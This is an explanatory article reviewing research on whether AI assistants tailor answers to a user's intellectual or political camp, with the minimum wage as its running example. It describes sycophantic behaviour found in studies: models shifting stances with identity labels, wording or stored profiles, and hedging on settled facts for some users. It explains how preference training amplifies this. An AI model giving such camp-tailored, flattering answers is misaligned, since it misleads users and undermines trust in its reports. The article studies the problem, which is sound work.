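# How AI assistants should answer users who belong to feuding intellectual camps

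## What makes a question contested between camps, and what can an assistant do with it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People ask assistants whether immigration lowers wages, whether a drug trial used the right statistics and whether AI could end the human race. Those who ask such questions often belong to a group that already has an answer, and can name the group that has the opposite one. The assistant can agree with the user, argue the opponents' case, set out the dispute without taking a side, say who is right, or decline to answer. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about which it should do. Most of their evidence comes from party politics in the United States, but the same difficulty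 arises wherever people argue in groups.

### Camps outside party politics

A camp is a group whose members share a known position on a disputed question and see another group as opponents. Political parties are camps, but so are many groups that don't run in elections. A question is contested when informed people disagree about it because the evidence is inconclusive, their values differ, or both.

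Statistics has had two camps, Bayesians and frequentists, for about a century. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so the analyst starts from a prior estimate and revises it as data come in. Frequentists treat a probability as the rate at which something would happen over many repetitions, and they judge a method by how often it would lead to a wrong conclusion. A Bayesian and a frequentist can agree on every number in a drug trial and still disagree about whether the analysis should have used a prior.

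Economists are also divided into schools, with a neoclassical mainstream and various critics of it, and these schools influence their judgment more than they admit. In *Who Said or What Said?*, Javdani and Chang (2019) showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries fifteen statements by prominent economists and randomly varied the name attached to each. Agreement with the same words fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the name belonged to someone further from the mainstream, and by more than a third of a standard deviation when there was no name. Yet 82% of the participants said that one should judge a statement by its content alone. Javdani and Chang rejected the explanation that participants were using the name as evidence of how reliable the claim was likely to be, partly because specialists in the relevant subfield shifted as much as everyone else, and partly because the size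 of the shift depended on the participant's politics.

The argument over AI has produced a newer pair of camps. People who worry most about present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, mostly use the name "AI ethics", and people who worry most about catastrophe or extinction mostly use "AI safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped collaborations across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% stayed inside one field or the other. According to the paper, critics of safety research say that speculative catastrophes draw money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, while critics of ethics research say that engineers cannot easily turn a call for justice into a change to a model.

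Open conflict between AI safety and AI ethics research is rare. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted about 3,500 papers from the two fields and put only 32 under "radical confrontation". About 95% hardly engaged with the other field, but that includes papers on unrelated technical points, so the figure measures distance more than hostility. The two authors also warn against the caricatures that every safety researcher cares only about the far future and every ethics researcher denies that AI can do much. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique from the present-harms side, complains that none of the 2,182 safety papers it covers names Black communities. But only 28 of those papers deal with catastrophic risk, which counts against the first caricature. If a user says they work in AI safety, an assistant that assumes they study extinction will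 often be wrong.

### Four kinds of dispute inside one question

Suppose that a union organiser and a libertarian shop owner each ask an assistant whether a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers. The question matters in practice. *Sixteen states will raise their minimum wages on January 1*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank on the labour side of the debate, reports that the coming US increases will raise pay for more than 6.6 million people. This one question can contain several disagreements, which an assistant needs to handle differently.

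Part of the minimum wage dispute is an open empirical question about how many jobs are lost when the minimum rises. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, the economist Milton Friedman (1966) thought this question accounted for most of the disagreement. He argued that both sides wanted a living wage for everyone. Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty, while opponents predicted that it would put enough people out of work to increase poverty, so progress in economics could in principle bring them together.

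Seventy years of studies have not done so. In an influential analysis of 138 minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016, Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer found that jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared, while almost exactly as many appeared just above it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalyzed the same data. They point out that the earlier team divided employment by population, so if a state's population shrinks after an increase, the ratio can hold steady even as jobs disappear. With a constant population in the denominator, they find significant job losses. Economists also disagree about what the studies show as a whole, which Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, find more puzzling than the disagreement among the studies themselves. The Economic Policy Institute published *Most minimum wage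 studies have found little or no job loss*, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites Neumark and Shirley for the opposite conclusion.

Camps can also have conflicts of value, which Friedman thought secondary. He allowed that two people might agree on a law's consequences and still disagree about the law. For example, according to an essay at Econlib, early supporters of the minimum wage such as Sidney and Beatrice Webb expected it to reduce employment, just as its opponents did. They favoured it for that reason, because they considered the people it would shut out of work "unfit". The organiser and the shop owner are far from holding such views, but they could accept the same estimate of job losses and weigh it differently against the raise for everyone who stays employed. The owner may also hold that the state has no right to forbid a bargain that worker and employer both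 want, an objection that can't be settled with employment figures.

Values also affect how people interpret evidence. Franco Modigliani, whom Javdani and Chang quote, said in 1977 that he and Friedman could draw different conclusions from the same results because Friedman was so sure government intervention was bad that only a lopsided estimate would change his mind. An assistant therefore cannot assume that two camps agree on the facts and disagree only about goals.

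Some disputes are about words. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what an expression means. His test is to bar the expression and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. If they can, the dispute is about more than words, and they now have a clearer version of it. The organiser and the owner could try this with "help". Without the word, they would have to talk about hourly pay, the number of jobs, hours of work or household income, and one of these can rise while another falls. For example, Penn LDI's *When Higher Minimum Wages Don't Mean Higher Incomes* (2026) reports research by David Powell in which minimum wage increases can lower household income for many women and their children.

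Professional economists also have trouble with wording. When the Kent Clark Center asked a panel of them whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states, Judith Chevalier of Yale noted that the question did not include the words "substantially lower". Abhijit Banerjee of MIT wondered whether a doubling of wages with a 1% fall in employment would count as a yes or a no. It can be just as unclear whether a loss is "small". One study estimated that California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food chains reduced employment by 2.7%, or about 18,000 jobs. Richard McKenzie, writing for the Cato Institute, observes that supporters of such laws quote the percentage to the public, while opponents quote the number of jobs.

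Disputes about words can still matter. Whether an act counts as torture is at one level a verbal question, as Chalmers says, but the answer changes how people treat the act. The dispute over the name "AI safety" is similar. Many people reserve the name for preventing catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against that usage and holds that the issue is more than semantic, because a definition can set the boundaries of a whole discipline.

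Finally, a camp may deny a fact that the evidence has settled, such as the human contribution to recent global warming. Informed people do not disagree about such a fact, so an assistant that presents the two positions as equally supported creates false balance. In the minimum-wage debate, claiming that no study has ever found job losses denies a settled fact, and so does claiming that every study has. It is harder to decide which other facts are settled, because the people who decide belong to camps too. Friedman thought the evidence that a rapid increase in the quantity of money goes with rising prices was about as convincing as a controlled experiment, and he complained that each new inflation brought denials that the money was the cause, "not only by the lay public". Other economists thought the question was still open.

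### Why membership shapes belief

People can make a fair guess at what a union organiser thinks a minimum wage does to employment, even though union membership is not evidence about employment. Psychologists explain the link partly by myside bias, the tendency to weigh and produce evidence in favour of what one already believes. According to *Bias in bias recognition*, people readily see this bias in others but seldom in themselves. Open-mindedness does not protect against it much. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* describes myside bias as an exception among cognitive biases, most of which are weaker in open-minded thinkers. Knowledge of the subject may help more. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, students who knew more about the issue beforehand showed less of the bias.

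The legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition adds a motive. Some beliefs signal membership in a group, and people use their reasoning to defend them because giving one up could damage their standing with friends and colleagues. The economist David Card's experience shows that this risk is real. His work with Alan Krueger found that modest minimum-wage rises eliminated few jobs, and he said in *Interview with David Card* (Clement, 2006) that the research lost him many friends, who thought the pair "traitors to the cause of economics as a whole".

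A more surprising part of Kahan's theory has held up poorly. He and his colleagues gave people a small table of made-up results, about gun control for some and a skin cream for others, and asked what the results showed. People who were good with numbers read the table more accurately, except when the right answer went against their politics. The most numerate people were therefore the most polarised, as if they had used their skill to reject unwelcome results.

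Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, and most of that gap remained after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs. But numeracy helped by the same amount whether or not the answer was welcome. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, also failed to reproduce Kahan's pattern when they grouped people by political identity, though it did appear when they grouped them by prior attitude to the issue. The finding that people read data in their own side's favour therefore looks solid, but the idea that able reasoners do this most does not. This is mildly good news for anyone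 designing an assistant, because it suggests that people can understand clear evidence even when it is unwelcome. Yu and Opfer found that accuracy rose by 75% when they drew the same data on number lines, whichever side the data favoured.

### Five answers to the organiser and the owner

Both users ask the same question, but an accommodating assistant tells the organiser that a rise would lift pay with almost no job losses, and tells the owner that it would make the least skilled workers too expensive to employ. Accommodation is a form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when this makes its answers less accurate or candid. Here the assistant shifts the substance of its answer towards the known position of the user's camp.

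An assistant that steelmans the other side states the strongest version of a view the user does not hold. It would give the organiser the best case that employers respond to a minimum wage by cutting jobs, hours and benefits. It would give the owner the best case that employers have some power to hold wages down, so a modest minimum wage need not reduce hiring.

An assistant could give both users the same neutral synthesis, setting out the main positions fairly, saying what economists agree on and what they dispute, and taking no side on the disputed part. It could instead give a verdict, concluding that a rise of a given size would, or would not, leave most low-paid workers better off, and explaining why. Or it could refuse, saying only that it does not take positions on political matters. Google's Gemini did roughly this in 2025 tests for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative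 AI inevitable?*, although the testers had asked for the chatbot's own preferences, which neither the organiser nor the owner wants to know. An assistant can also mix these answers, for example by giving a verdict on the likely job losses and staying neutral on how much they matter.

### What the assistant has to go on

To accommodate a camp, or to steelman its opponents, an assistant needs some sign of which camp the user belongs to. The plainest sign is a statement such as "I organise care workers" or "I own a hardware shop". Wording can reveal as much, since people who say "starvation wages" and people who say "government price-fixing" tend to belong to different camps. Many assistants also have a memory feature, which stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, so a user's mention of the union in March may affect an answer in June. (The Brookings testers switched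 memory off where they could.) All of these signs can mislead. A shop owner might favour a higher minimum wage because it also binds cheaper competitors, and a student might use a camp's vocabulary only to ask what it means.

What the assistant does with such a sign depends heavily on its training. A model that has only learned to continue text is not yet much of an assistant, so developers add preference training, which moves it towards answers that raters prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. In other versions, another AI model picks. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. A wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction that a rater would choose the higher-scoring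 answer. The assistant then answers further prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each choice is recorded without a reason, so if the organiser compares two answers on the minimum wage and picks the first, the data do not show whether it was better argued or merely on the organiser's side.

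## Do assistants change their answers to suit the user's camp?

Assistants do change their answers to suit the user's camp, at least on political questions. Researchers usually check with an identity-swap test, which keeps the question fixed and changes only the information the model is given about the user. The baseline stance is the position the model takes without that information, and the stance shift is how far its answer moves when the information is added. An assistant can have a strongly one-sided baseline but no stance shift, for example if it gives a union organiser and a shop owner the same answer. Researchers mostly agree that answers shift, but they disagree about how large the shift is in ordinary use and whether to call it sycophancy.

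### One sentence about the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran a simple version of the test. They collected 30,990 responses to political questions from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from the Political Compass Test (a popular online quiz), a similar Pew Research Center quiz, and about 1,500 items from Pew's opinion surveys. Some prompts contained only the question. Others began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

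The Pew surveys record how Democrats and Republicans answered, so Törnberg and Schimmel could measure how far each model's answer was from each party's. The middle column below shows results for the 500 items that divide the parties most. The last column comes from a follow-up on 30 of those items.

| What the prompt revealed about the asker | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' (range across six models) | How often models guessed that the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
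|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Adding one sentence that described the asker as conservative cut the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. All six models went from giving mostly Democratic-leaning answers to giving mostly Republican-leaning ones. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved from the left half of the scale to the right half. GPT-4o also moved right but stayed in the left half.

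The progressive sentence changed answers much less than the conservative one. On the researchers' distance scale, the conservative sentence brought answers 0.081 closer to Republicans', and the progressive sentence brought them only 0.010 closer to Democrats'. The paper's headline figure, an eightfold asymmetry, comes from these two numbers, but the exact ratio doesn't mean much because the smaller number is so close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel ran the test three more times and averaged the results, the leftward shift disappeared. Counting items instead of measuring distances gives a milder contrast, with shifts of 28 to 62 points for the conservative sentence and 10 to 17 for the progressive one.

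The most likely explanation is that the models had little room to move left. A model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions can move much further right than left. The models that leaned furthest left at baseline also moved furthest right for a conservative user (a correlation of 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel take this as evidence against the theory that the models have a fixed left-wing ideology and resist conservative users. A correlation across only six models is weak evidence, but the size of the swing is also hard to reconcile with resistance.

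They also offer an explanation for the baseline. Before each of the 30 follow-up questions, they asked the model which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, almost as often as they did for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the unknown asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their descriptions, mostly citing the multiple-choice format. Audits of political bias may therefore partly measure how models respond to researchers.

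Some of the paper's other results suggest that an assumed academic audience explains only a small part of the lean. The models placed the unknown asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. And when the prompt introduced the asker as a retiree filling in a postal survey, the answers moved right by less than a tenth as much as they did for a conservative Republican. If the assumed audience were the main cause, the retiree prompt should have moved them more. A model's guess about what people want to hear may also reflect the answer it would have given anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt, and they point out that a neutral prompt is hard to define.

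### Identity cues and opinion cues

An identity cue, such as "As a conservative Republican" or "I own a hardware shop", names a group the user belongs to without stating their opinion on the question. An opinion cue, such as "this increase will close half the shops on my street", states the opinion but doesn't name a group. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*.

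The study used 450 political dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each turned into a short news item with evidence for both sides. Thirteen models wrote opinions of up to 200 words on these items under four conditions. In the first, the model saw only the news item. In the second, it also saw a description of the user's political group, one of nine that Pew has identified in the American public, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In the third, it saw the news item and a first-person argument for one side that revealed nothing about the user's group. In the fourth, it saw all three. Three language models, two of them among the thirteen tested, graded every answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

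The identity cue alone moved all 13 models towards the position they associated with the group. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one cue tended to respond least to the other (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.76). Fu and colleagues measured the effect of each cue as the gap between a model's answers under right-wing and left-wing versions of the cue. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points for identity cues and −5.2 for opinion cues. The negative gap means that it moved away from the opinion the user stated. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion.

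One possible reason is that a model can endorse or dispute an opinion stated in the prompt, but if it sees only a group label, it must first infer what such people usually believe. A model could be swayed by one cue and not the other. The experiment doesn't establish the mechanism, and 13 models are too few to trust the exact ranking. But it does show that Kimi K2.5 would score well on a sycophancy test based only on stated opinions, which would miss its largest shifts.

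Fu and colleagues found that when a user supplied both a label and an opinion, the two together shifted the answer by less than the sum of their separate effects, and usually by about as much as the larger one alone. The models' average combined shifts ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 points, while the sums of their separate shifts ranged from 6.6 to 10.5. A shop owner who has already argued against the minimum wage therefore changes the answer only a little more by mentioning the shop.

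The cues can also conflict. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost seven points to the right, giving more weight to the user's label than to what the user had said. The size of this effect is uncertain because the graders agreed less often when both cues were present.

Shifts caused by a user's identity label may also be harder to notice. The graders found that 9% of baseline answers left out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 28% of answers to a stated opinion and 20% of answers to an identity label. An answer to a labelled user could look fairly balanced and still have moved several points, and a user who has expressed no opinion has little reason to suspect it. Fu and colleagues also gave five models political personas of their own. The personas changed the models' baseline stance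 but had almost no effect on how far a user could move the answer.

### Loaded words, premises and biographies

Many users mention neither a group nor an opinion, but their wording can reveal which camp they belong to. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, both from autumn 2026. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data and measured answers on a five-point scale.

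In one part of the study, the researchers asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for example using "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average. Among the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models averaged 4.2%, but they varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. The researchers acknowledge that the paired terms are not perfect synonyms. "Illegal" makes a claim that "undocumented" avoids, so some of the shift may be a response to a slightly different question.

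The researchers also built assumptions into the questions. One version might mention immigration's pressure on public services, and another its contribution to economic growth. These assumptions had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average, but this is weaker evidence of accommodation, because anyone asked about pressure on hospitals will talk about hospitals, whoever is asking.

Finally, they gave the models 2,700 invented biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology mattered most for every model. The gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other characteristics made very little difference, which suggests that these models don't infer much about a user's politics from age or race alone. This comparison excludes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave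 a usable answer to only 59% of the prompts, even after several attempts. Its failures were more common when the user was conservative, which is also a difference in treatment.

Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models accommodate conservatives more does not hold as a general rule. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared loaded wording with neutral survey questions, wording from the side that liberal biographies favoured moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording from the opposite side moved them by 0.23. The direction of the asymmetry seems to depend on the cue, the questions and the baseline. Vocabulary had its largest effects on questions about Gaza and gun control, at more than a point each, and its smallest on immigration, at 0.28. Differences between the three countries were small.

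### Longer conversations and stored profiles

All the experiments so far used a single prompt and a single answer. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) studied whole conversations. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, play the user and argue with ChatGPT or Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. It played five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in three tones. The characters argued for their views but never named their ideology.

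According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. But the characters had instructions to persuade the chatbot, and they ended the chat with a code word once they decided they had succeeded. Some of their positions were easy to accept, such as the claim that people have a right to question official medical claims. The characters also expressed their politics more clearly than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit for ordinary use.

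The factual questions that Bisbee and colleagues asked are more informative. At the end of each session, they asked ChatGPT whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. It plainly said no in more than 85% of its answers to centrists and liberals, but in only about 60% to 70% of its answers to the right-wing populist. Otherwise it tended to hedge, for instance by mentioning "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. But it told practically everyone that vaccines do not do more harm than good, and it blamed global warming on human activity whatever the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that how far ChatGPT accommodates users on matters of fact depends on how much room a question leaves for hedging.

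The chatbots also seem to have made assumptions about users that went beyond the users' arguments. ChatGPT recommended health-food and vegan restaurants to the anti-establishment progressive far more often than to any other character, although none of the characters had expressed a view about food.

Bisbee and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour with real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They compiled 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "voter fraud" and "voter suppression", and scored users and ChatGPT by which terms they used. They excluded conversations where the user had asked for a particular political perspective. Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's, even when they compared only conversations on the same topic. This shows that ChatGPT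 picked up its users' vocabulary, but not that it adopted their conclusions, since an assistant can repeat the words "voter fraud" to say that it is rare.

An assistant with a memory feature can draw on earlier conversations as well as the current one. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent about 90 queries each, and the researchers used these histories in two ways.

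In the first test, Jain and colleagues asked models for personal advice about ten situations in which users of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted how often a model failed to suggest any wrongdoing. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 30% of the time. With a stored profile condensed from a student's conversations, that rate rose by 45 percentage points. Profiles raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. The full conversation histories had much smaller effects on Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. This result is more about flattery than camps, but it suggests that a short profile can influence an answer more than the conversations it summarises.

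The second test, on politics, used the conversation histories without the profiles. Two models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, once with the student's history and once without. The students then rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference. But where a student rated the model's guess about their politics, based on the history, as very accurate, explanations came about a quarter to half a point closer to their views than where the model could infer nothing. Most of the students' conversations had little to do with politics, so this test is probably closer to everyday use than a prompt that opens with a party label, and the shift it found is smaller.

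Neither test used the memory of a commercial product. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, did, on a small scale. They gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They stored these either in its memory or in its custom instructions, a box where users can describe themselves, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers to the "Republican" accounts used "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the "Democratic" ones used "democracy" and "global" more. Eight questions and three accounts can't support an estimate of how common this is, but they do show opinions from one chat affecting the answers in another. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated the bare statements ten times, and only began to save the opinions after a longer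 discussion that included reasons for them.

### Accommodation or steerability?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, doubt that shifts towards the user's camp are sycophancy. They gave six models, now several generations old, 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that helps voters compare their views with those of the parties. The models had to reply "Agree", "Disagree" or "Neutral". One version of the prompt introduced the user as a member of the German parliament ("I am..."), and the other told the model to answer as that politician ("You are..."). The two versions had about the same effect, although the researchers had expected the first to move answers only part of the way towards the politician's party and the second to move them all the way. For example, agreement with Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats rose by 8.7 percentage points when the prompt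 said "I am Friedrich Merz".

Batzner and colleagues concluded that the models were personalising their answers to the context. Their 2025 version attributes the shifts to steerability, a model's ability to adopt a perspective when asked. This is a reasonable objection to calling the shifts sycophancy, because a model given a politician's biography and a statement to agree or disagree with may take the biography as a request to answer from that politician's point of view. Some definitions of sycophancy also require an objectively wrong answer, and there is no objectively correct answer to whether refugees should have a right to family reunification.

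But their main result also supports the opposite conclusion. "You are Friedrich Merz" is a request for role-play, and "I am Friedrich Merz" is not. If a model treats them alike, the second user gets a role-play answer without asking for one and may take it for the assistant's own assessment. The user's camp has then changed the answer, whether that serves the user well or misleads them. Fortune (2025) reported a similar concern from researchers on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about elections, who saw a trade-off between responding to a user's direction and staying neutral.

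The objection applies to some of the later experiments too. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be an oddly worded request for a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that models predicted an unknown asker would want a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained nothing they could take as an instruction, and that models with a fixed ideology should have changed their answers less in response to the conservative sentence. They accept that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes to the effect. Fu and colleagues told their models that they were writing for a user with the given background, which is close to asking for a tailored answer.

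A fairer test is whether answers still change when nobody has asked for a perspective. They did when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only the vocabulary of a question, and when the characters in *AI Pandering* argued without naming their politics. Evidence from WildChat also suggests that they do, so steerability can't account for all of the shift. But these experiments mostly test the effect of the user's words and arguments. The evidence on group labels alone, as when the organiser mentions the union in passing, comes from experiments whose prompts are easier to mistake for instructions. The students' ratings of political explanations are the best evidence that a model also adapts to views it has only inferred, and that effect was modest.

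The other common objection is that people rarely ask an assistant to choose between "agree" and "disagree". A model that has to pick one letter can't say "it depends", so a slight shift in emphasis may look like a change of sides. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested this by also asking for written answers of up to 50 words. For open-weight models, changing the vocabulary reversed the model's position in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of written ones. For closed models, the rates were 7.3% and 1.2%. Surveys seem to exaggerate how often loaded words reverse a model's position, but they don't create the effect, since every model's written answers still moved in the expected direction. For eight of the ten models, premises had a larger effect on written answers than on multiple-choice ones. The study used biographies only with multiple-choice questions, so the best comparison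 for identity cues is the experiment by Fu and colleagues, where all 13 models shifted in free text.

### Philosophers, statisticians and economists

The best-known test beyond party politics comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Perez and colleagues wrote prompts in which an invented user introduced themselves, revealed a view, and asked a multiple-choice question. Some questions were political, while others came from disputes among philosophers or among researchers who study how computers process language. On the philosophy and language-processing questions, the largest models chose the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Those models are long obsolete, and the test had the weaknesses of any forced choice, but it does show that models also accommodated users' views outside party politics.

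There is little newer evidence on such camps, because the 2026 experiments that measured stance all used political questions. The closest evidence on schools of economics comes from *AI Pandering*, in which characters asked chatbots for reading suggestions. Grok recommended the economist Thomas Piketty only to the anti-establishment progressive, while ChatGPT spread some left-leaning authors more evenly across the characters. A user's politics therefore affected which economists Grok suggested, but the experiment doesn't show what either chatbot would tell a neoclassical economist and a critic of the mainstream about the same study.

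Assistants may well shift their answers for intellectual camps too. A model that can supply a "Committed Conservative" view of energy policy can surely supply a frequentist view of prior probabilities, since the label largely implies the position. But Bisbee and colleagues found little movement on questions with settled answers, and much of a statistical dispute consists of calculations that both camps accept. An identity-swap test could easily settle the matter. A researcher would describe the same drug trial in every prompt, introduce the user as a Bayesian in half of them and a frequentist in the other half, and compare the advice. The same design would work for "I work in AI safety" and "I work in AI ethics", where it would also show whether models respond as if everyone in AI safety studies extinction.

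## Why do assistants take the user's side?

Assistants take the user's side partly because developers train them on human approval, and people approve of agreement. This is the usual explanation, but models already tend to agree with users before that training begins. Memory features and commercial pressure then add to the tendency.

### Raters slightly prefer agreement

The classic evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They studied hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated or implied beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being picked.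 Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choice. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured more truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later found a preference of similar size in the same data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs, equally agreeable in 39.6% and less agreeable in 24.9%. That is a gap of 10.6 points in favour of agreement. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

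Much of raters' preference for agreement is reasonable, because users are often right. When a user's factual claim was valid, raters in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by about 14 points. But they also favoured it when the user's claim was contested, by 8 to 10 points on factual matters and 15 to 20 on moral ones. In Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement by only 1 point on contested factual claims and 3 points on contested moral ones. How much raters like agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what the developer asks them to do.

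Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's opinion. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that shared opinions matter most when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Suppose union organisers prefer answers that favour the minimum wage, shop owners prefer answers that oppose it, and both rate answers to their own questions. The simplest rule that fits all their choices is to agree with whoever is asking. Recruiting equal numbers from each camp would not prevent a reward model from learning that rule.

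AI raters can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria played down those values. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause this problem. When they chose values at random, agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

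### How training magnifies a small preference

Even a preference of 55 to 45 could explain the shifts in identity-swap tests, because training can magnify it. Shapira and colleagues prove this magnification in general, and a simple case shows how it works.

Suppose an assistant can give the organiser one of two answers, one that agrees and one that doesn't, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Reward models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

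P(agreeing answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference in scores))

For a probability of 55%, the difference must be ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has strength 0.1, training tries to maximise:

average score − 0.1 × distance from the original model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/0.1), then rescales the results so they add up to one. The odds of agreeing therefore rise by a factor of e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. An assistant that originally agreed half the time now agrees about 88% of the time.

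This result is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 lowers agreement from 88% to 73%, and using the nearly even split in Community Alignment instead of 55 to 45 gives only 57%. The 55 to 45 split matches hh-rlhf if ties are divided equally. Leaving ties out makes the split 59 to 41 and raises agreement to 97%. The starting point also matters, since a model that originally agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing only about 7% of the time.

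The calculation assumes that the reward model learns raters' preferences exactly, that training reaches the theoretical optimum, and that the two answers earn different scores only because one agrees with the user. In practice, raters also care about accuracy, which can outweigh agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 agreeing answers and 64 correct ones. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correct answers scored higher on most of them.

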